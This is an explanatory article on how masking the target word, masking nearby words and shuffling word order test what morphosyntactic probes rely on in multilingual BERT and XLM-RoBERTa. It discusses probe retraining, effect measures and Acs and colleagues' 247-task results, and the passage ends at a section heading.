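# Testing what a probe relies on: masking the target word, masking its context and shuffling word order in masked language models

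## Probes, masked language models and the two possible sources of a probe's accuracy

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then computes with those vectors. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors to predict a property of the input, such as the case of a noun or the tense of a verb. If the probe predicts the property well on sentences outside its training data, the vectors must carry information about it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, lists probing among the key methods for models that read a text in both directions, which are the models discussed here.

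*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its experiments with the sentence "Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and read it out loud". Suppose a probe receives the model's vector for "read" and correctly answers "past tense". The spelling doesn't determine the tense, since "read" is both a present and a past form. The rest of the sentence does, both because the present form after "he" would be "reads" and because "and" joins "read" to "ripped", which is clearly past. If "opened" replaced "read", the ending alone would show the tense, but the probe would give the same answer and earn the same point. The score therefore doesn't show whether the label came from the word or from the sentence around it, and for "read" it doesn't even rule out a lucky guess.

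### How context gets into a word's vector

Masked language models learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which researchers at Google presented in *BERT* (2018). During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text at random, and the model has to predict the original token at each of those positions. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token, a special symbol that stands in for the hidden word, replaces 10% with random tokens from the vocabulary, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask token does not occur in the tasks for which people later adapt the model, and a model trained to predict only at masked positions would be poorly prepared for ordinary text.

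So the mask token appears at roughly one position in eight throughout training, and the model learns how to handle it. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for inspecting such models, points out that the mask token's initial vector holds no information about the missing word, so the model must predict the word from its internal representations of the rest of the input.

The model first splits the text into word pieces, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which BERT's vocabulary breaks into "scroll" and "ing", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. The English model can represent text containing millions of different words with about 30,000 pieces. The splitting matters a good deal for grammar because many languages mark case, number or tense with an ending, which may well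 become a separate piece.

Each piece then gets a starting vector from the embedding layer, the model's first layer. BERT forms it by adding a vector for the piece itself, a vector for its position, and a vector that marks which of two input sentences the piece belongs to. The other words have not yet influenced this vector, so "read" would have the same one in any sentence that had "read" in the same place.

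That changes in the layers above. The base-size model has twelve, and each updates every vector through a mechanism called attention. For a given position, the layer compares that position's vector with the vectors at all positions and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then transforms the vectors, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the position's existing vector. After one such layer, the vector for "read" can contain information from "he" and "ripped". After two, it can also contain information that those vectors took from other words in the first layer. BERT's attention covers both sides of a word, while in GPT-type models each position can draw only on itself and the positions to its left.

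Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, measured how much information a word's vector contains about the words around it. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", took one word's final-layer vector from BERT, and trained a classifier to predict a property of a different word, such as whether the subject was singular or plural from the vector for "questioned". When they tested number, they used only past-tense verbs, whose form in English does not change with the subject. They ran the same test on GloVe vectors, an older kind that is the same for a word in every sentence. Accuracy with these stayed at chance except when the vector belonged to the word whose property was being predicted. The information the classifier found in BERT's vectors about other words therefore came from the context.

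BERT's vectors strongly encoded the subject's number and animacy at every position, though less so at the object noun. The classifier recovered the subject's gender almost perfectly from the subject noun, but only about 75% of the time from other words, where guessing would give 50%. The sentences were short and artificial, so the percentages may not apply to real text. Still, the results show that a word's vector can also contain information about other words in the sentence.

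Some probing tasks require a word's vector to contain information about its context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb. In "love is blind", only the words that follow show that it is a noun. A probe given just the vector for "love" can reliably identify its part of speech only if the model has encoded enough of the sentence in that vector.

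### The probe and the frozen model

Researchers keep the model frozen while training the probe. They run sentences through the finished model and adjust only the classifier's parameters. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) used the same arrangement to look for sentence structure in word vectors. Probing is meant to show what the model's vectors held before the probe was trained. If training also changed the model, a good score might mean only that the model had learned the property from the probing data. Acs and colleagues add the practical reason that there is far too little grammatically annotated text to train models as large as the two they study, which have 178 million and 278 million parameters.

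The two models are multilingual BERT (mBERT), which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa, which covers 100 languages and was trained only to predict masked words. Both have twelve layers above the embedding layer and use vectors of 768 numbers. XLM-RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 250,000 word pieces, compared with 118,000 for mBERT, so it splits words less often. mBERT still splits the average target word (the word whose property the probe must predict) into 3.1 pieces, and XLM-RoBERTa splits it into 2.6.

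A word in several pieces has several vectors, and the probe needs one. Acs and colleagues tried the first and the last piece on each task and kept whichever did better on the development data, which was the last piece in 98% of tasks. At that piece they take the vector from the embedding layer and from each of the twelve layers above it and form a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=0}^{12} w_i\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

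Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the vector from layer $i$, with the embedding layer as layer 0, and $w_i$ is that layer's weight. The thirteen weights are positive, sum to one, and are trained along with the probe. The weighted sum $\mathbf{x}$ goes into a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which outputs a label such as "past" or "plural". The whole probe has about 40,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the model's.

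The weighted sum combines the target word's form and its context into a single vector. Layer 0 contributes only the last piece of the word, often a suffix, while the upper layers contribute vectors that already include information from the context. The learned weights show little about which of these the probe relies on, because they were generally close to equal. Even in the task with the most uneven weights, the largest was only about 2.2 times the smallest.

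### The 247 tasks

Each task in this study combines a language, a part of speech and a grammatical feature, such as English verb tense or Hungarian noun case. The sentences and their correct labels come mainly from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages with a grammatical annotation for each word. Acs and colleagues used four features (case, gender, number and tense) and four parts of speech (adjectives, nouns, proper nouns and verbs). Fourteen of the sixteen possible pairings occur, because nouns and proper nouns do not have tense. Adjectives have tense only in the Estonian data.

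That yields 247 tasks in 42 languages from 10 language families. About 60% of the tasks have two labels and another 20.6% have three. Hungarian noun case has the most, with 18. The tasks are unevenly spread across languages, with 13 for Russian, 12 for Icelandic, two for English and one each for Afrikaans, Armenian and Persian. Almost a third are in Slavic languages. Any average over the 247 tasks therefore gives more weight to European languages with rich inflection, and the researchers call the small number of non-European tasks an important limitation.

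Each task has 2,000 sampled sentences for training, 200 for development (used, among other things, to decide when to stop training) and 200 for the final test. Sentences run from 3 to 40 words and average about 20. No label may be more than three times as frequent as another, and no word may be a target in more than one of the three sets. If "read" is a target in training, it cannot be a target in the test, although it may still appear elsewhere in a test sentence.

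The rule stops the probe from memorising a label for each word, but the probe can still use the word's form. For example, the Finnish ending "-ssa" marks location inside something, and a probe that has learned this can apply it to nouns that were not in its training data.

With 200 test sentences, an accuracy of 90% on a single task has a standard error of about two percentage points from the random choice of sentences alone, so small differences on one task mean little. Averages over all 247 tasks are much steadier. Each accuracy is a mean over ten runs from different random starting points.

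### What the accuracies leave open

On unaltered sentences, the probes average 90.4% accuracy with mBERT and 91.8% with XLM-RoBERTa. The majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label, averages 41.0%. It varies widely by task, since the guess is right about half the time or more when there are two labels and far less often when there are 18. The averages by feature and part of speech follow, with mBERT first and XLM-RoBERTa second.

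| Feature | Adjectives | Nouns | Proper nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 87.6 / 90.5 | 88.8 / 91.4 | 87.5 / 89.3 | 88.5 / 90.9 |
| Gender | 87.6 / 86.3 | 87.2 / 88.6 | 75.6 / 76.5 | 88.0 / 88.5 |
| Number | 96.4 / 97.1 | 93.5 / 95.1 | 89.2 / 90.1 | 95.8 / 97.0 |
| Tense | 98.0 / 99.5 | – | – | 91.7 / 94.1 |

Accuracy is above 86% for everything in the table except the gender of proper nouns. The scores vary little, considering how differently languages mark these features. Finnish and Hungarian express case through suffixes, so a probe could do well using only the noun's last subword. German nouns mostly keep the same form, and the article in front of them shows the case, often ambiguously. Accuracy on German noun case is lower, at 72.9% for mBERT and 80.7% for XLM-RoBERTa, and the probe must be relying heavily on context there. Recognizing this requires knowledge of German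 grammar, because the score alone could equally mean that the model handles German nouns poorly.

The many phrases that mark a feature more than once are harder still. In Spanish "las casas blancas" ("the white houses"), the article, the noun and the adjective all show the plural. A probe trained to predict the number of "casas" could rely on the final "s", on "las", or on both, and its accuracy would be the same in each case. More test data of this kind would not show which clue the probe uses, because every new sentence would also mark the number more than once.

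Nor does it help much to count ambiguous word forms. Acs and colleagues found that 6.5% of the words in the full annotated texts of their 42 languages have more than one possible analysis for the four features. The share is probably an underestimate, since a rare form that occurs only once cannot show up as ambiguous. Taken at face value, it means that a complete dictionary of word forms could match the probes' accuracy without looking at the sentence at all. But the probe has no such dictionary. It has 2,000 examples and a vector in which word and context are already mixed, and for an unfamiliar noun with an odd ending, the article next to it may be the easier clue. The count describes what the texts would allow, which is a different matter from what the probe relies on. (Critics of probing have a further worry, that a score may reflect the classifier and the dataset as much as the model.)

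To separate the two sources, Acs and colleagues remove one of them by changing the input. They hide the target word, hide words near it, or shuffle the word order, and measure how far accuracy falls from 90.4% and 91.8%.

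## How a perturbation test is run and scored

A perturbation test repeats the probing experiment on sentences that researchers have altered in one particular way. The alteration is the perturbation. For a single task, such as English verb tense, Acs and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a perturbation and apply it to the task's sentences, in the training data and the test data alike. The labels stay the same, so the correct answer for "read" is still "past" after a mask token has replaced the word.
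2. Run the altered sentences through the frozen model.
3. Take the vectors from all thirteen layers at the target word's last piece, or at the mask token if the perturbation hid the target.
4. Train a new probe on these vectors, with new layer weights.
5. Measure the new probe's accuracy on the altered test sentences.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 from other random starting points, average the ten runs, and compare the result with the accuracy on normal sentences.

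The probe is small, so this takes little computing time. Acs and colleagues' runs averaged seven seconds, so ten runs for each combination of five perturbations, 247 tasks and two models would take about two days on one graphics processor.

The table shows the five perturbations on the sentence about Hermione's letter, with a square for each mask token.

| Perturbation | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
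| None | Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and **read** it out loud. |
| Mask the target word | Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and ▢ it out loud. |
| Mask two words to the left | Then he ripped open Hermione's ▢ ▢ **read** it out loud. |
| Mask two words to the right | Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and **read** ▢ ▢ loud. |
| Mask two words on each side | Then he ripped open Hermione's ▢ ▢ **read** ▢ ▢ loud. |
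| Shuffle the words | and open **read** Then letter . it out he ripped 's Hermione loud |

None of the masks in this example removes the main evidence for the tense. Masking two words to the left hides "letter and" but leaves "he" and "ripped", while the two words to the right had no bearing on the tense to begin with. Shuffling removes no words at all, though it moves "he" from before "read" to after it. Other sentences have their clues in other places, which is why the test needs a whole task's worth of them. (Acs and colleagues describe the shuffle as rearranging the context around a fixed target, but in their printed example "read" moves from ninth place to third.)

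### Retrained probes and fixed probes

Step 4 uses a retrained probe, but researchers could instead keep the probe they trained on normal sentences and test it on vectors from the altered ones. This fixed probe measures something different from a retrained probe.

A retrained probe tests whether the label can still be recovered from the remaining input. Suppose researchers mask "casas" in the Spanish phrase "las casas blancas". The vector at the mask token may still contain information from "las" and "blancas", both plural, and a new probe can learn to use it. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, the context was enough to recover the label, but the original probe may still have relied on the final "s" of "casas".

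A fixed probe comes closer to showing what the original classifier relied on, because it is that same classifier. If it fails once the plural "s" has been masked, it depended on something that the masking changed. But masking does more than remove the "s". The probe was trained on vectors at real words and now receives vectors at mask tokens, which may differ in ways unrelated to number. It could therefore fail even though the plural is still easy to recover from the new vectors.

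This problem had already come up in research on feature importance, which tries to identify the parts of an input that matter most to a model's prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued for retraining the model on the altered inputs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant average colour, an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore reduced the loss from 76 points to 13, so most of the original drop can't have been due to missing information.

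The remove-and-retrain method tests rankings of pixel importance. It replaces the pixels ranked most important, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A sharp fall in accuracy counts as evidence for the ranking.

They also tried it on artificial data. Each example consisted of sixteen numbers:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

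The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The fixed vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four of the sixteen numbers contain information about $z$. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ adds a shared random disturbance to all sixteen in varying amounts, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative numbers.

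They count this as a failure of testing without retraining because it makes useless inputs look important.

The shared disturbance is present in all sixteen numbers, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it out of the other four, and the best-fitting model does. The original model therefore depended on those twelve numbers, although the retrained models worked without them. Both results are correct, because the first measures what the original model used and the second measures whether a retrained model needs it.

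Hooker and colleagues note two limits of their method. The retrained network is not the one under study, and removing an input that matters may not lower accuracy if the same information is available elsewhere. A fall in accuracy after retraining is therefore good evidence that the removed input was informative, but unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it was uninformative. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, taking this redundancy into account. They mask the words ranked most important, retrain, and repeat the process on the masked text, so that words carrying the same information as the masked ones can move up the ranking.

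Acs and colleagues retrain the probe for every perturbation, so their results show what a probe can still recover from the altered sentence. A probe trained only on the original sentences would probably lose more accuracy, as the image classifier did, but part of that extra loss would come from vectors unlike those it was trained on.

### Mask tokens as unfamiliar input

Hooker and colleagues retrain the whole network, whereas in probing, researchers retrain only the probe and keep the language model frozen. The new probe can adapt to the vectors the model produces for masked sentences, but the model can't adapt to the masking. If the model handles a masked sentence badly, information that is still in the words may never reach the target's vector, and accuracy falls just as it would if masking had removed that information.

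A mask token is itself an input, so masking the word before "read" replaces that word's contribution to the vector for "read" with the mask token's own.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to tests on unfamiliar input for a different reason from Hooker and colleagues. They accept that, in a single trained model, replacing part of the input causes the drop, but they worry about how people interpret it. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The model had no examples of this input to learn from, so its answer depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings that the designers chose. Any importance score that uses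 this answer as its baseline depends on them too. A fixed probe has much the same weakness when researchers mask the target, although the surrounding words still differ from sentence to sentence.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how well the models still classified the text. Using mask tokens worked well, as did blocking all attention to the removed words. Replacing a word's starting vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. This supports using mask tokens in probing, though these models had been further trained on a classification task.

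Their remedy is to include masked text in that further training, giving the model each input twice, once whole and once with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of only 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing words improved by as much as 22.9 points. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, take a similar approach but vary the share of masked tokens from 0% to 100%. Researchers can then test the model itself, without retraining it for each test. A comparable probe would be trained on normal and perturbed sentences together, and would fall between the fixed and retrained kinds.

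Madsen and colleagues also warn that retraining can leak the correct label: if the choice of words to mask depends on the label, the mask positions can reveal it. The perturbations in the table avoid this because the masks are always at the same distance from the target. A frozen model also avoids the other risk they mention, that further training makes a model lose its ability to handle mask tokens.

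During BERT's training, masks filled about 12% of positions. Acs and colleagues report an average sentence length of 20.5 words, which mBERT splits into 38.2 pieces. If one mask token replaces each hidden word, masks fill about 3% of positions when the target is hidden and about 11% when two words on each side are hidden. On average, even the heaviest masking in the table would then stay below the training rate.

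The average includes some harder cases. In a five-word sentence with the target in the middle, masking two words on each side leaves only the target. This arrangement is also unusual in training, which places masks at random. If each position had an independent 12% chance of being masked, four particular positions would all be masked only about once in 4,800 cases. Dividing credit between word positions requires far heavier masking, since Acs and colleagues mask every combination of positions, up to the whole sentence. Those inputs are often well outside anything in the model's training, so low accuracy on them is harder to interpret. Shuffled sentences contain no masks, but they are also unfamiliar because the training text was in normal order.

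### From two accuracies to an effect

The comparison in step 6 needs a scale. Acs and colleagues use the share of the original accuracy that a perturbation removes, which they call its effect:

$$E = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{normal}}$ is a probe's accuracy on normal sentences, and $A_{\text{perturbed}}$ is the accuracy on perturbed ones for the same task and model. An effect of 50% means that accuracy has halved. A negative effect means that it has gone up. With mBERT, masking the target lowers average accuracy from 90.4% to 75.8%, so the effect is

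$$1 - \frac{75.8}{90.4} \approx 0.16$$

or about 16%.

That makes the loss look smaller than it is, because accuracy has a floor well above zero. A probe that received no useful information could still match the majority baseline, which averages 41.0%. Even a total loss of information would produce an effect of only about 55%. An alternative is to divide the lost points by the points that the probe had gained over the majority baseline:

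$$\frac{90.4 - 75.8}{90.4 - 41.0} = \frac{14.6}{49.4} \approx 0.30$$

On this scale, target masking removes about 30% of the probe's gain over guessing. Acs and colleagues use a similar floor when they divide credit between positions, subtracting the accuracy on fully masked sentences.

The choice matters most when tasks have different numbers of labels. The dataset's rules allow one label to be three times as frequent as another, so always guessing the most common label can be right up to 75% of the time with two labels, but at most 15% with 18. The invented tasks below all fall from 95% accuracy to 76%, an effect of 20% relative to the starting accuracy.

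| Task | Majority baseline | Points above baseline | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, uneven | 75% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Two labels, even | 50% | 45 | 19 | 42% |
| 18 labels | 10% | 85 | 19 | 22% |

The perturbation has destroyed nearly all the information the probe could use in the first task, but has left more than three quarters of it in the last. The same effect may therefore reflect very different losses for English noun number, which has two labels, and Hungarian noun case, which has 18.

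The baseline version, however, becomes unstable when a probe barely beats guessing. With mBERT, accuracy on the gender of Icelandic proper nouns is only 58.4%, and with 200 test sentences the standard error is about 3.5 points. If guessing were right 45% of the time, the standard error would be about a quarter of the gain over guessing. The effect formula is much steadier because it divides by the full accuracy. This is a fair reason to keep it as the standard measure, provided readers check the baseline before comparing tasks.

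Acs and colleagues compute the effect for each task and then average the 247 results, which is not quite the same as computing one effect from the average accuracies. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 90% on one task and from 50% to 40% on another. The effects are 10% and 20%, which average 15%. But average accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, an effect of 13.3%. Averaging the effects gives more weight to losses on tasks where accuracy started low.

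For target masking in mBERT, the two methods agree to within rounding, at 16.18% and 16.15%. For shuffling they give 6.74% and 6.42%, so shuffling must lower accuracy by a larger proportion on the tasks that were already difficult. The 30% above also comes from average accuracies. Averaging over the separate tasks could change it by more than these differences, because the baselines vary much more from task to task than the accuracies do.

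## Masking the target word

When a mask token replaces the target word, the probe receives the vector at the mask's position. Any information about the hidden word in that vector must come from the other words through attention.

### What the vector at a mask token contains

A masked language model uses the final-layer vector at a mask token to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the words that tend to occur in similar contexts. The vector therefore reflects which words would fit, including whether most of them are plural or in the past tense, and the model learns this without grammatical labels.

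An example with English noun number uses two sentences, "These ▢ were on the desk" and "She put the ▢ in the drawer". It assumes only four possible words to keep the arithmetic simple, and the probabilities are invented.

| Word | These ▢ were on the desk | She put the ▢ in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| keys | 50% | 18% |
| letters | 48% | 22% |
| key | 1% | 33% |
| letter | 1% | 27% |
| Total for plural words | 98% | 40% |

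In the first sentence, "these" and "were" both agree with the missing noun, so it has to be plural. The context doesn't show whether the word was "keys" or "letters", but the probe only has to predict its number. In the second sentence, no other word shows the noun's number, since "the" goes with both singular and plural nouns. If the hidden word was "letters", the correct label is still "plural", but the best a probe can do is predict "singular", which is right for 60% of sentences like this. A better model wouldn't help, because the noun's number can't be determined from the rest of the sentence.

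Changing the grammar of a sentence changes what a model predicts at a mask. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) masked a noun, or its determiner or adjective, then changed the number or gender in the sentence and compared RoBERTa's predictions before and after. Changing the number affected the predictions more than changing the gender did. Changing the gender affected predictions for determiners and nouns more than for adjectives.

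A single context word often supplies most of the information about a masked word. Chinese puts a classifier between a numeral and a noun, as in "one ▢ cat", and the choice of classifier depends largely on the noun. In *From BERT to LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the classifier and had BERT choose among 172 candidates, which it did correctly 62.31% of the time. Accuracy fell to 33.19% when they blocked attention to the noun, but only to 58.35% when they blocked attention to everything before the classifier. These figures are for BERT's own predictions, without a probe.

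*Morph Call* (2021) used probes on masked words in several multilingual models. A masked word's properties were harder to recover than a visible word's, but the probes could still infer them from the context. The probes did best on Russian case, where predictions were most accurate in the middle and higher layers and sometimes less accurate in the last few. Training the models further on part-of-speech tagging mostly lowered the scores, by almost 10% in some Russian tasks, or made them unstable.

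How much agreement information reaches the mask may also depend on which words the model had to predict in training. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, proposes a second phase of training that preferentially masks words that agree with another word, while protecting the context needed to inflect them. The hypothesis is that this will help with tasks that rely on agreement. A model trained this way might well lose less accuracy under target masking, even if the language and the probe stay the same.

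### When a linear probe can succeed from context alone

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, explains mathematically why learning to predict words should help with predicting other labels. The theory covers prediction from the words on both sides and from the preceding words only. Its linear probe receives only the vector that the model built from the context, and scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. When the target word is masked, a probe likewise receives only a vector built from the context.

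Wang's example is the phrase "traveled to Jordan". "Jordan" can be a person or a country, but many of the other words that fit after "traveled to" name places, so the context is evidence for the label "location" even when "Jordan" is hidden.

In the theory, the model has a vector $E_v$ for each word $v$ and computes a vector $\Theta$ from the context. It predicts

$$\hat{p}(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(E_v \cdot \Theta)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(E_{v'} \cdot \Theta)}$$

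The evidence for a label $k$ is the total probability of the words that favour it, with a weight for how strongly each one does:

$$S_k = \sum_v s_k(v)\, p(v \mid \text{context})$$

The weight $s_k(v)$ is 1 for a word that always has label $k$, and 0 for a word that has it in at most a fraction $\tau$ of its uses, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. "Keys" has weight 1 for "plural". If "sheep" is plural half the time, it has weight 0 for any threshold of one half or more. In the two invented examples, the evidence for "plural" is 0.98 and 0.40.

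Suppose all words favouring label $k$ had the same vector $\bar{E}_k$. Under the model's predictions, $S_k$ would then be proportional to $\exp(\bar{E}_k \cdot \Theta)$, so $\log S_k$ would be $\bar{E}_k \cdot \Theta$ plus a constant for that label and a term shared by all labels. The shared term doesn't affect which label has the largest $S_k$, so a linear probe could compare the labels exactly. If the vectors are only close together, the probe can still compare the labels approximately.

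The main result for probes limits the excess error $R$, which is how much more often the probe is wrong than the best possible classifier with the same context. With some constants combined, the bound is

$$R \le C\left(\frac{A}{n} + \frac{2\epsilon_p}{\rho_0} + \frac{D^4B^4}{16} + C'\delta_s\right)^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}$$

It holds with high probability once the number of labelled examples, $n$, is large enough. The four terms in the brackets are separate sources of error:

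- $A/n$ is the cost of training the probe on a limited number of examples.
- $2\epsilon_p/\rho_0$ is the cost of inaccurate word predictions. Here $\epsilon_p$ is the model's average prediction error and $\rho_0$ is the least total evidence, over all labels, that any context provides.
- $D^4B^4/16$ is the cost of treating different words as if they had the same vector. $D$ limits the distance between the vectors of words favouring the same label, and $B$ limits the length of $\Theta$.
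- $C'\delta_s$ is the cost of any mismatch between each label's share of the evidence and its true probability in that context.

The exponent depends on $\beta$, which is larger when two labels are more rarely almost equally likely. For $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 2/3, so reducing the sum in the brackets to an eighth of its value reduces the bound to a quarter.

The theorem also assumes that words favouring the same label occur in similar contexts and that no word is too rare. The labelled examples must be independent of the data used to train the model, but their contexts must follow the same distribution. The remaining conditions are more technical and include bounds on the size of the vectors and the probe's best weights.

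Noun number meets some of these conditions very well. If every noun form is clearly singular or plural, the evidence for "plural" equals the true probability of a plural, so $\delta_s$ is zero. The condition of similar contexts is harder to meet. "Keys" and "opinions" are both plural, but they appear in very different sentences, and the contexts of "keys" are probably closer to those of "key". $D$ may therefore be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

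A probe could still succeed, because the theorem gives sufficient conditions and not necessary ones. Suppose, in an arrangement outside Wang's theorem, that each noun's vector were the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its number, $u_{\text{pl}}$ or $u_{\text{sg}}$, and that every noun had both forms. The meaning parts would cancel when the probe compared the two labels:

$$\log\frac{S_{\text{plural}}}{S_{\text{singular}}} = (u_{\text{pl}} - u_{\text{sg}}) \cdot \Theta$$

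This is linear in $\Theta$ however different "keys" and "opinions" are. Real word vectors would fit the pattern only roughly.

A small excess error doesn't imply high accuracy either. In the sentence about the drawer, a probe with no excess error is still wrong 40% of the time. Wang illustrates the theory with a small simulation, in which a model learned to predict the next of 48 artificial tokens from the previous three. The excess error of linear probes fell as the number of labelled examples rose from 50 to 1,000. Wang leaves to future work the question of how well the theory describes large language models.

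### One mask token for the whole word

Acs and colleagues replaced the target word with a single mask token, however many pieces the word had. Using one mask token per piece would reveal roughly how long the word was. If a noun is one piece in the singular and two in the plural, a probe could learn that two masks mean "plural" without using any other word in the sentence. Its accuracy would then depend partly on the word's form, which the masking is meant to hide.

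However, a single mask between complete words suggests a word that is one piece long, because BERT's vocabulary contains only pieces. The target words average 3.1 pieces in mBERT, so the true word often isn't among the candidates. The vector may still reflect its number or case, because shorter words with the same grammar also fit the gap, but the match is probably worse in languages that build long words out of many endings. In early experiments, Acs and colleagues found a negligible difference between the two ways of masking, so neither problem seems to have affected the averages much.

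Zhang and colleagues were scoring whole words, so they gave each candidate classifier as many masks as it had tokens, one or two, and added the log probabilities.

### How far accuracy falls

Target masking does more damage than any of the other four perturbations.

| Model | Target visible | Target masked | Effect | Share of the gain over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.4% | 75.8% | 16.2% | 30% |
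| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.8% | 80.0% | 12.7% | 23% |

The probes make about two and a half times as many errors as before, but they keep most of their advantage over the majority baseline. The two models have thus learned a good deal about which grammatical forms fit a gap. (A small character-level network that learned only from the probing data drops much further, from 85.0% to 60.2%.)

XLM-RoBERTa's lead over mBERT grows from 1.4 points to 4.2 when the target word is masked. Masking removes the word's pieces, so XLM-RoBERTa's larger vocabulary can't help with that word, and the wider gap must come from how the model represents or uses the context. The vocabulary could still contribute by splitting the surrounding words into fewer pieces.

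### Differences between features and languages

Acs and colleagues describe the verb tasks as relying almost exclusively on the verb's own form, which makes sense because languages usually mark tense and number on the verb itself. The masked word in "She ▢ the door" could be "opens" or "opened". A subject can show the verb's number, but many languages allow speakers to leave the subject out. Spanish "llegaron tarde" ("they arrived late") becomes "▢ tarde", where the masked verb could just as well be the singular "llegó" ("he or she arrived").

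At the other extreme, masking an adjective has little effect on the gender and number tasks. An adjective takes these features from its noun, so the noun and the article still show them. In "las casas blancas", for example, "las" and "casas" are both feminine and plural, and they remain visible when "blancas" is masked. Results for nouns, which are the source of the agreement, resemble those for verbs, except in the grammatical case tasks.

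Masking the target word has a moderate effect on case on average, but this average combines languages that express case differently. Some use a suffix on the word, while others rely on separate words, such as prepositions or articles, which target masking leaves in place.

This helps explain the difference between the Uralic and Indic languages. Masking the target has an effect of more than 20% in the Uralic family (here Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian) with both models. In Finnish, "Hän juoksi ▢" ("she ran ▢") could end with "taloon" ("into the house"), "talosta" ("out of the house") or "talossa" ("in the house"). The masked suffix was the only sign of the case. Finnish adjectives agree with their nouns in case, so a sentence with an adjective before the noun would lose less information about case.

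The effect is small in Hindi and Urdu, the two Indic languages. In both, a noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition governs it. A postposition is like an English preposition but follows the noun. For example, "kamrā" ("room") becomes "kamre" in "kamre mẽ" ("in the room"). If "kamre" is masked, "mẽ" still shows that the noun was oblique.

Grammar may not explain the whole difference. The Uralic case tasks have many labels, so their majority baseline is low and accuracy has further to fall. Each family also has few tasks, 20 for Uralic and 10 for Indic, and the spread between tasks within a family is often larger than the family's average effect. Agreement and suffixes are good explanations for the direction of these differences, but the exact sizes are less reliable.

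### What a large or a small drop shows

A large drop means that the original probe had information that the new probe couldn't get from the vector at the mask. The simplest explanation is that the target word supplied it, but a word can do this without marking the label itself. German "der" is nominative before a masculine noun such as "Mann" ("man"), and genitive or dative before a feminine singular noun such as "Frau" ("woman"). Neither noun has a case ending here. Masking the noun hides its gender, so "der ▢" could be any of the three cases.

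A large drop also doesn't prove that the context was uninformative. Even if the representation at the mask encoded the relevant clue, 2,000 training sentences may have been too few for the probe to learn to use it.

A small drop shows that the context is enough to recover the label, but not that the model used that context to build the visible word's vector. The vector at "blancas" differs from the vector at a mask in the same place, and each has a probe with its own weights.

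Another result from Acs and colleagues suggests how often the visible word's form would also have been enough. Probes that see normal sentences but use only mBERT's embedding layer, where the vector contains no context, average about 80% accuracy. With masked targets, the average is 75.8%. Both figures come from the same test sentences, so at least 55.8% of the answers must be correct in both cases (80 plus 75.8, minus 100), though some of those will be lucky guesses. For much of the data, then, the last piece of the word and the surrounding sentence are each enough on their own, and the accuracy after masking doesn't show which of them the probe used when it had both.

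## Masking the surrounding words

Context masking hides the words near the target instead. Acs and colleagues masked two words to the left of the target, to its right or on each side, with the following results.

| Masked words | mBERT accuracy | mBERT effect | XLM-RoBERTa accuracy | XLM-RoBERTa effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | – | 91.8% | – |
| Two to the left | 88.4% | 2.3% | 90.3% | 1.6% |
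| Two to the right | 89.1% | 1.5% | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Two on each side | 86.0% | 5.0% | 87.9% | 4.4% |

Even four masks do much less damage than hiding the target, which costs mBERT 14.6 points. The changes are especially small for verbs.

### How the two sides cover for each other

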